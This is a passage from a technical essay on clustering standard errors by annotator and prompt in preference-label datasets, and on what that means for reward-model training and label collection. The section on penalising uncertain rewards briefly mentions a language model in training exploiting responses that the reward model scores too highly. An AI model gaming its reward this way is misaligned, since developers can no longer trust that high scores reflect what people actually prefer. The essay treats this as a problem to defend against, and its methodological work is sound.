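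We think the bootstrap's excess variance decided that verdict. At least 61 labels must have changed between the two versions, so the naive standard error is at least 0.35 points. Subtracting two naive variances of that size narrows the interval just enough to exclude zero, and it would narrow further if more labels changed. Dependence through people like Gus would widen the interval, but nobody has measured it. The effect of averaging is therefore borderline, and whether it counts as significant depends on which correction the analyst uses.

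Another of their results deserves more caution than the headline effects. Of the 110 added decisions, 106 concerned labels with a clear overall choice, and the rule was wrong on 16 of those (15.1%), compared with 0.7% of the decisions that didn't need inferred weightings. The gap is about four naive standard errors, so it would become insignificant if the ratio of corrected to naive standard errors were slightly above 2. The ratio is probably lower, because so few decisions are spread over dozens of people, unless a handful of annotators supplied most of them.

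These results show that large effects in MultiPref can withstand two-way resampling. They don't include the weight on length or a win rate between two models, so we still can't tell from published figures how large $r$ is for those signals. They also cover only the busier annotators, because Pan and colleagues required at least 50 earlier labels and ten later ones from each person.

### When there are no identifiers

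Pan and colleagues ran a different check on HUMAINE, whose participants compared two models on four criteria and named an overall winner. The researchers wanted rules that derive a winner from the criteria and contradict the participant's overall choice less than 2.5% of the time. HUMAINE has no participant identifiers, so they couldn't cluster by participant. Instead, they assumed various design effects and checked how large the effect had to be before each rule stopped qualifying.

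Their main rule allows one criterion to count for up to twice as much as another, and decides only when every such weighting gives the same winner. It would still qualify with a design effect of 16 (a standard-error ratio of 4). The loosest rule chooses whichever model leads on more criteria. It contradicted 404 of 17,621 participants' choices, or 2.3%, so it was close to the limit. It qualified under Holm's correction for testing seven rules but not under Bonferroni's, and a design effect of 1.33 was enough to disqualify it under Holm's too.

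Most people took part in HUMAINE only once, so we expect the true design effect to be close to 1. Repeat participants therefore should not change the main rule's result, while the loosest rule's result was already in doubt before considering dependence. For any dataset without identifiers, dividing $|z|$ by 1.96 gives the ratio at which a signal would lose its significance, and the analyst can judge whether that ratio is plausible given the number of labels per person. The ratio for the emoji effect in Compar:IA is just under 2, which would be unremarkable if typical users had voted as often as MultiPref's annotators but very surprising if most had voted once.

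### Verdicts that changed in other data

Clustering standard errors has overturned published findings outside preference labelling. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest illustration of the range of results at risk. The researchers asked ten language models about contentious political issues, phrasing each question in words, or with assumptions, that belong to one side of the debate. They measured how far each model's answers moved towards that side under two ways of phrasing and two answer formats.

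All 40 of the resulting effects were significant when they treated 23 combinations of topic and country as independent. Because the same topic can appear in three countries, they also clustered by topic, and 38 effects remained significant. The two that lost significance had the smallest t-statistics of the 40, at 2.47 and 2.58, and the next smallest was 3.81. If the clustered tests used nine degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of topics, the standard errors of these two effects grew by factors of about 1.6 and 1.4. A factor of 1.6 would have put any effect with a t-statistic below about 3.6 at risk of losing significance, and only these two were that low.

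The same paper also includes data structured much like crossed preference labels. The models answered survey questions from 2,700 invented users, whose profiles combined a political ideology with a race, gender, age and level of education. Every profile was paired with the same questions, much as annotators in a crossed design label the same prompts. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues clustered by both question and profile, several coefficients for race and age were no longer statistically significant. Those effects were tiny to begin with. No attribute other than ideology explained more than 1.9% of the remaining variance in any model's answers, while ideology explained 10% to 37%.

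The result supports the idea that two-way clustering most affects small contrasts between groups of people. It can't show how large $r$ would be for human annotators, because invented profiles lack the private tastes that make one person's labels alike. The profiles are also every possible combination of the listed attributes, not a sample of users, so clustering by question alone might have been enough.

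*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied clustering to the ranking of the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Without clustering, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small for the test to resolve reliably. Clustering by subject raised that number to six. Kotawala's standard is stricter than ordinary significance because it requires an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size, which corresponds to a $z$ of 2.80.

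After we converted the published figures to the 1.96 standard, six gaps were significant without clustering, and three of those had a ratio noticeably above 1.2. The table lists them with three results from earlier sections.

| Result | Naive $z$ | $r$ | Range at risk ends at | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, rank 4 against 5 | 14.79 | 5.61 | 11.00 | yes |
| MMLU-Pro, rank 5 against 6 | 4.04 | 2.60 | 5.09 | no |
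| MMLU-Pro, rank 8 against 9 | 2.68 | 1.37 | 2.69 | no, but on the line |
| Armed disputes and joint membership of organisations | 5.5 | 4.0 | 7.8 | no |
| Trade and the GDP of exporter and importer | 4.58 | 2.35 | 4.61 | no, but on the line |
| Offensiveness ratings by Black annotators | 4.0 | 3.6 | 7.0 | no |

The largest ratio in the table is for ranks 4 and 5, even though two questions from the same subject have a correlation of only 0.036 in which model does better. The ratio is large because each subject has about 859 questions. HH-RLHF's annotators gave even more labels each, so a similar correlation within annotators would have at least as large an effect there. The gap between ranks 4 and 5 remains significant only because, at 6.6 percentage points, it is very large for a test of this size.

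The choice of cluster also changed how many MMLU-Pro gaps were unresolved. When Kotawala assigned questions to 14 groups at random, the number returned to four, as it should. Splitting each subject in half left five unresolved. Grouping questions into four difficulty levels left all nine unresolved, but those levels were based on how often the same ten models answered correctly, and an estimate from only four clusters is unreliable.

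Clustering by subject is also arguably unnecessary unless the goal is to learn which model would be ahead in subjects that MMLU-Pro leaves out.

The dyadic re-analyses of disputes and trade by Aronow and colleagues and by Harrison and Jacho-Chávez show that a result can be four or five naive standard errors from zero and still not be significant after correction. But each country is in many pairs, and in the disputes data the same pairs recur year after year, so dependence can build up far more than in a dataset like PRISM. In preference data, the closest counterpart to these results is a signal that pools votes on many pairs of models, such as the weight on length in Compar:IA.

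## What should change in training and in label collection?

Correcting a standard error doesn't change the reward model, because clustering only changes the estimate of how far off the fitted weights might be. When training is a logistic regression on feature differences, as in the linear case Liu and colleagues describe, a developer gets the same weight on length with naive, one-way or two-way standard errors. A language model trained against that reward model would also write the same responses.

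Correcting the standard errors can still affect training when a developer's choices depend on how certain an estimate is. What to resample or hold out depends on the choice.

### Keeping or removing a feature effect

Suppose annotators appear to prefer bold text, and a developer is deciding whether to keep that effect in the reward or set its weight to zero. The relevant standard error is clustered by both annotator and prompt, because the reward model will be used for new people and new prompts.

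Requiring significance at the 5% level is stricter than necessary for this choice. If the true weight is $\beta$ and the estimate $\hat\beta$ has standard error $s$, setting the weight to zero gives a squared error of $\beta^2$, while keeping the estimate gives $s^2$ on average. We don't know $\beta^2$, but we can estimate it with $\hat\beta^2 - s^2$, so keeping the estimate looks better when $|\hat\beta|$ is more than about 1.41 standard errors. With the ratio of 1.68 we calculated for MultiPref's annotators, the correction would change this choice for estimates between 1.41 and 2.37 naive standard errors from zero. A developer who thinks bold text is undesirable may want to remove its effect regardless of how certain that effect is.

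If software uses the labels to pick features, the same annotators' tastes influence both which features it picks and how large those features' weights look. The developer should pick features using one set of annotators and prompts and estimate the weights using another.

### Weighting and filtering response pairs

Weighting labels does change the training loss. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability for each annotator, meaning the chance that the person's label matches an assumed true preference. Suppose the language model in training gives the annotator's choice a probability $p$, and the annotator's reliability is $\eta$. The estimated probability that the label is correct is

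$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

If $p$ is 0.3, a label from an annotator with reliability 0.9 gets $w = 0.79$. The same label from an annotator with reliability 0.6 gets $w = 0.39$, so it counts more for the response the annotator rejected than for the one they chose. During training, the method updates each annotator's reliability towards the average $w$ of their labels.

Cao and colleagues tried this on MultiPref with a separate reliability for each of the 227 annotators. They used these reliabilities to modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses with reference answers, the length-controlled win rate of a Llama model rose from 36.7% to 41.1%.

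Each annotator's reliability links that annotator's labels, but the method has no term for what labels on the same response pair share. If all four annotators notice an error that the model doesn't detect, the method treats their labels as four separate mistakes and lowers all four reliabilities. It can also give a low reliability to a careful annotator with a lasting minority taste, because it assumes one true preference for everyone.

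The reliability estimates come without standard errors. Even if we could see which labels were correct, an estimate of 0.85 would have a standard error of 2.6 points with 184 labels and 8 points with 20. Before excluding an annotator, a developer should resample prompts, keep all the labels on each prompt together, and refit the model each time. Resampling annotators would be wrong here because the decision concerns one person. To find out whether weighting helps in general, the developer should compare weighted and unweighted models on labels from people who weren't in the training data.

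The benefit of filtering by agreement is even less certain, because four labels give little information about a single pair. If 70% of people would prefer one response, four random annotators are unanimous 25% of the time and split evenly 26% of the time. A rule that keeps unanimous pairs and drops even splits will therefore often keep one such pair and drop another by chance. Filtering may still improve training on average, but the developer should test it on unfiltered labels, because filtering the test set too would raise accuracy just by removing hard pairs.

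Strength of preference is another possible basis for weighting. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) checked whether strong preferences in HelpSteer3 are more reproducible. They set aside one annotator's vote on a response pair and kept only cases where the remaining annotators agreed on the winner. The held-out vote agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when their preferences were weak and 100% of the time when their preferences were strong, a difference of 3.65 points (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32).

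Khorasani and colleagues computed the interval by resampling whole prompts, which allows for dependence between votes on the same pair but not between one annotator's votes on different prompts. Only about 118 dissenting votes produce the whole difference, so a few annotators who often dissent could have some influence. We doubt that they change the conclusion, because the standard error would have to be about 5.5 times as large for the interval to reach zero. HelpSteer3 has about 19 labels per annotator, and this analysis used a tenth of the prompts, so each annotator contributed roughly two votes.

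A bigger concern is that NVIDIA had already filtered HelpSteer3's labels for agreement. When two annotators strongly prefer one response and a third prefers the other, the third rating is far from the other two, so the filter may have removed the dissent this audit was meant to detect. Resampling the remaining labels can't recover any that were removed.

### Choosing between two reward models

To compare two models, a developer can get a suitable standard error by clustering the differences between their scores on each label. The developer must also choose which labels to hold out, and that choice determines what the measured accuracy describes.

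| Annotators in the test set | Prompts in the test set | What the accuracy describes |
|---|---|---|
| also in training | new | the same workforce labelling more prompts |
| new | also in training | other people's views of the same prompts |
| new | new | other people's views of other prompts |

The last row is closest to how developers will use most reward models. Khorasani and colleagues split their training data by prompt, so one annotator's labels can still fall on both sides of the split. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) includes a split by annotator, in which the same posts can appear on both sides.

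*Multiway Cluster Robust Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2019) offers a template for holding out both annotators and prompts. It divides each kind of cluster into $K$ groups, holds out one group of each kind, and trains only on observations that involve neither held-out group. With five groups of annotators and five of prompts, about 64% of labels can be used for training and 4% for testing. The other 32% involve a held-out annotator or a held-out prompt, but not both, so the developer can't use them for training or testing. In MultiPref, that would leave about 26,800 labels for training and 1,700 for testing. Repeating the process for all 25 combinations would test on every label once, but it would require training each reward model 25 times.

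Holding out whole clusters also reduces how many people the model learns from. *Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence* (2026) gives an example with 50 clusters of each kind, where holding out half of each lowers the effective training sample from 50 to 25.

When accuracy on held-out labels is itself the result, splitting by annotator changes the quantity being measured. *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units* (2026) finds that keeping clusters together in a split makes little practical difference in large samples, but that finding concerns predictions used as an intermediate step in estimating something else. The two-way version also assumes bounded cluster sizes, which is doubtful for annotators who give hundreds or thousands of labels.

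The evidence on how much unseen annotators matter is mixed. OpenAI's reward models were about three points less accurate for contractors outside their training data. Eldagla and colleagues found almost no gap in Community Alignment. They trained a reward shared by all users on 140 annotators, and it beat the original reward model by 2.9 points on 60 others. The gain was 3.0 points in their main experiment, which tested on annotators from the training data. Testing on unseen annotators matters most when one of the reward models uses information about individuals, as *RE-PO* does, because that model has more opportunity to learn the habits of a particular workforce.

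### Penalising uncertain rewards

A language model in training can learn to exploit responses that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. To make this less likely, a developer can subtract a penalty from scores that the labels support only weakly. Because preference labels identify only differences between scores, the penalty should depend on the uncertainty in a response's lead over some reference response to the same prompt. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the penalised lead is

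$$\hat\beta^\top d - \kappa\sqrt{d^\top V d},$$

where $d$ lists the feature differences between the two responses, $V$ is the two-way covariance matrix of the weights, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty.

If clustering multiplied every standard error by the same number, the developer could get the same result by changing $\kappa$. The correction matters because it affects some features more than others. Suppose response A is one unit longer than the reference, and response B is one unit more relevant. The estimated weights are 0.10 for length and 0.09 for relevance, each with a naive standard error of 0.02. With $\kappa = 1$, A scores 0.08 and B scores 0.07. If people differ more over length than over relevance, the corrected standard errors might be 0.05 for length and 0.03 for relevance. A then scores 0.05 and B scores 0.06, so the language model learns to write B instead.

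For a neural reward model, the developer can retrain the final scoring layer on many crossed-bootstrap samples and measure the variance of the scores. The crossed bootstrap overstates this variance, so the developer should subtract twice the variance obtained by resampling individual labels, provided the result stays positive. Training several copies on the same labels with different random seeds is not a substitute, because all the copies learn from the same people.

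### When many annotators are wrong in the same way

Clustering can't correct a bias that many annotators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider annotators whose preferences shift under sustained stress. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from people in that state, and the stress raises their probability of choosing a certain kind of response by $\delta$, the overall probability rises by $f\delta$, regardless of the correlation between annotators.

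In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, a 15-point shift affects a fifth of labels, which moves the average by three points. The table applies this example to a response that would otherwise win 50% of the time, with 1,000 annotators who work in groups of 200 and give one label each. We calculated the intervals from their effective sample sizes.

| Correlation within groups | Effective number of annotators | Expected estimate | 95% interval |
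|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 53% | 50% to 56% |
| 0.1 | 48 | 53% | 39% to 67% |
| 0.2 | 25 | 53% | 33% to 73% |

The wider intervals include the right answer, 50%, only because they include almost every value. With 100,000 annotators in 500 such groups and a correlation of 0.1, the interval would run from 51.6% to 54.4% and exclude 50%. Majority voting doesn't help either. If three annotators vote independently and each has a 53% chance of choosing the response, the response wins the majority 54.5% of the time, which is even further from 50%.

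Training can then magnify the error. A shift from 50% to 53% raises the response's lead in reward by 0.12. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its starting point. If $\lambda$ is the strength of that penalty, then in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model the shift multiplies the odds of writing the favoured response by $\exp(0.12/\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds more than triple.

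This bias is a hypothesis, and most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation. But the same arithmetic applies to any shared bias, such as one caused by a misleading instruction or by the way a vendor trains its annotators. To detect a shared bias, a developer needs labels collected under different conditions, for example by having two vendors label the same response pairs or by randomly varying how much distressing material annotators see. With timestamps, the developer can also check whether preferences drift during a session or change when the instructions do.

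### How to spend a labelling budget

The developer has more control over precision before collecting labels than after. The next table compares four ways to collect 41,844 labels, the number in MultiPref. It uses the earlier design-effect formula with an annotator share of 0.01 and a pair share of 0.20, and assumes equal workloads and no dependence between different response pairs.

| Annotators | Labels per pair | Design effect | Correct standard error ÷ naive | Equivalent independent labels |
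|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 | 4 | 3.43 | 1.85 | 12,200 |
| 227 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.68 | 14,800 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2.01 | 1.42 | 20,800 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 29,700 |

Recruiting more people helps more than labelling more pairs. Raising the number of annotators from 227 to about 337 while keeping four labels per pair would give the same precision as moving to one label per pair, which requires four times as many response pairs. Spreading the same number of labels over 1,000 people would lower the standard error by 24%, almost as much as the 27% reduction from collecting unlimited extra labels from the original 227.

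Recruiting and training people costs money, so one label per person is rarely sensible. If adding an annotator costs $C$, a label costs $c$, and each pair gets $m$ labels, the most precise estimate of a mean for a given budget comes from about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\times\frac{1-a+b(m-1)}{a}}$$

labels per annotator, where $a$ and $b$ are the annotator and pair shares. With four labels per pair, $20 to recruit someone and $0.40 per label, this gives about 90 labels each. MultiPref's 184 labels per annotator would be the best choice if recruiting someone cost as much as about 210 labels.

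Some projects use far fewer people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per label. That is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or at least 4,000 per person on average. With an annotator share of 0.01, the naive standard error for a mean would be too small by a factor of more than six. Shared training may have made these annotators more alike than crowdworkers, which would reduce the factor. It could also have given them a shared bias, which the factor doesn't measure.

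A developer can also choose which comparisons to label. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives a policy that minimises variance by collecting more labels for comparisons where people disagree and where the answer most affects the result. The policy selects prompts and pairs of models, so the developer still has to spread the work over enough annotators.

### What repeated labels are for

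Our table favours one label per pair, and Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove a similar result for test sets in *Don’t Label Twice*. When two classifiers are compared using a fixed and large enough number of noisy labels, one label on each of many items is more likely to identify the better classifier than a majority vote on each of fewer items. If each label is correct 70% of the time, a majority of three is correct 78% of the time, which makes the expected gap between the classifiers 1.42 times as large. But using three times as many items improves precision by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73.

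The theorem has exceptions, for example when unlabelled items are expensive. It also assumes that each item gets a new random draw of labellers and that a correct answer exists. In preference data, a few people label many pairs, and the developer may want to know how opinion is split.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion for comparing models while accounting for variation in people's responses. For a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible. Pandita and colleagues found that the best number depends on both the measure and the data. When they kept track of raters, the best number for comparing a model's full distribution of answers with people's was 100 ratings per item in DICES and 20 in a dataset of social media comments. For accuracy against the majority answer,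 it was 40 in DICES and one in the social media dataset.

A second label on an item is often more useful than a third. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much each extra label on an item improved predictions of a panel's judgements in three datasets. In one, the first extra label reduced a standard measure of prediction error by 0.583 and the next by 0.221. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items, and the difference was significant in 14.

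With only one label per pair, a developer can't tell whether a surprising label reflects the responses or the annotator's inconsistency. If annotators also receive different kinds of prompts, their tastes are hard to separate from the effects of the prompts. Repeated labels solve both problems, but only some pairs need them. For example, 1,000 annotators could together give four labels to each of 2,000 randomly chosen pairs and one label to each of 33,844 others. The total would still be 41,844 labels, and the standard-error ratio would be 1.23, compared with 1.19 if every pair had one label. With the repeated labels, the developer could estimate a pair share of 0.20 with a standard error of about 0.01. Comparing experts with crowdworkers requires more pairs that both groups label, so that the effects of the response pairs cancel.

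### What to report

We suggest the following procedure for any signal estimated from preference labels:

1. Give each annotator a random code, keep it the same across releases, and publish it with every label. If privacy rules this out, compute the corrected standard errors before removing the codes and publish those.
2. Report the numbers of annotators, prompts and response pairs, not just the number of labels.
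3. Report the median and largest workloads and the effective number of annotators.
4. Show the naive and corrected standard errors side by side for each signal, and name the clusters.
5. State which annotators, prompts and models the conclusion covers, and whether the test set contains new ones.

The calculation needs no special software, because ordinary one-way clustering supplies all three terms of the two-way variance. In R, the `vcovCL` function in the `sandwich` package accepts annotator and prompt identifiers together. For comparing two models on items with several ratings each, Google Research publishes the Variance Estimation Toolkit (VET), which calculates p-values by simulation. Its original simulator draws ratings independently across items, so an analyst with annotator codes should instead resample whole raters and items, as Pandita and colleagues did with the toolkit.
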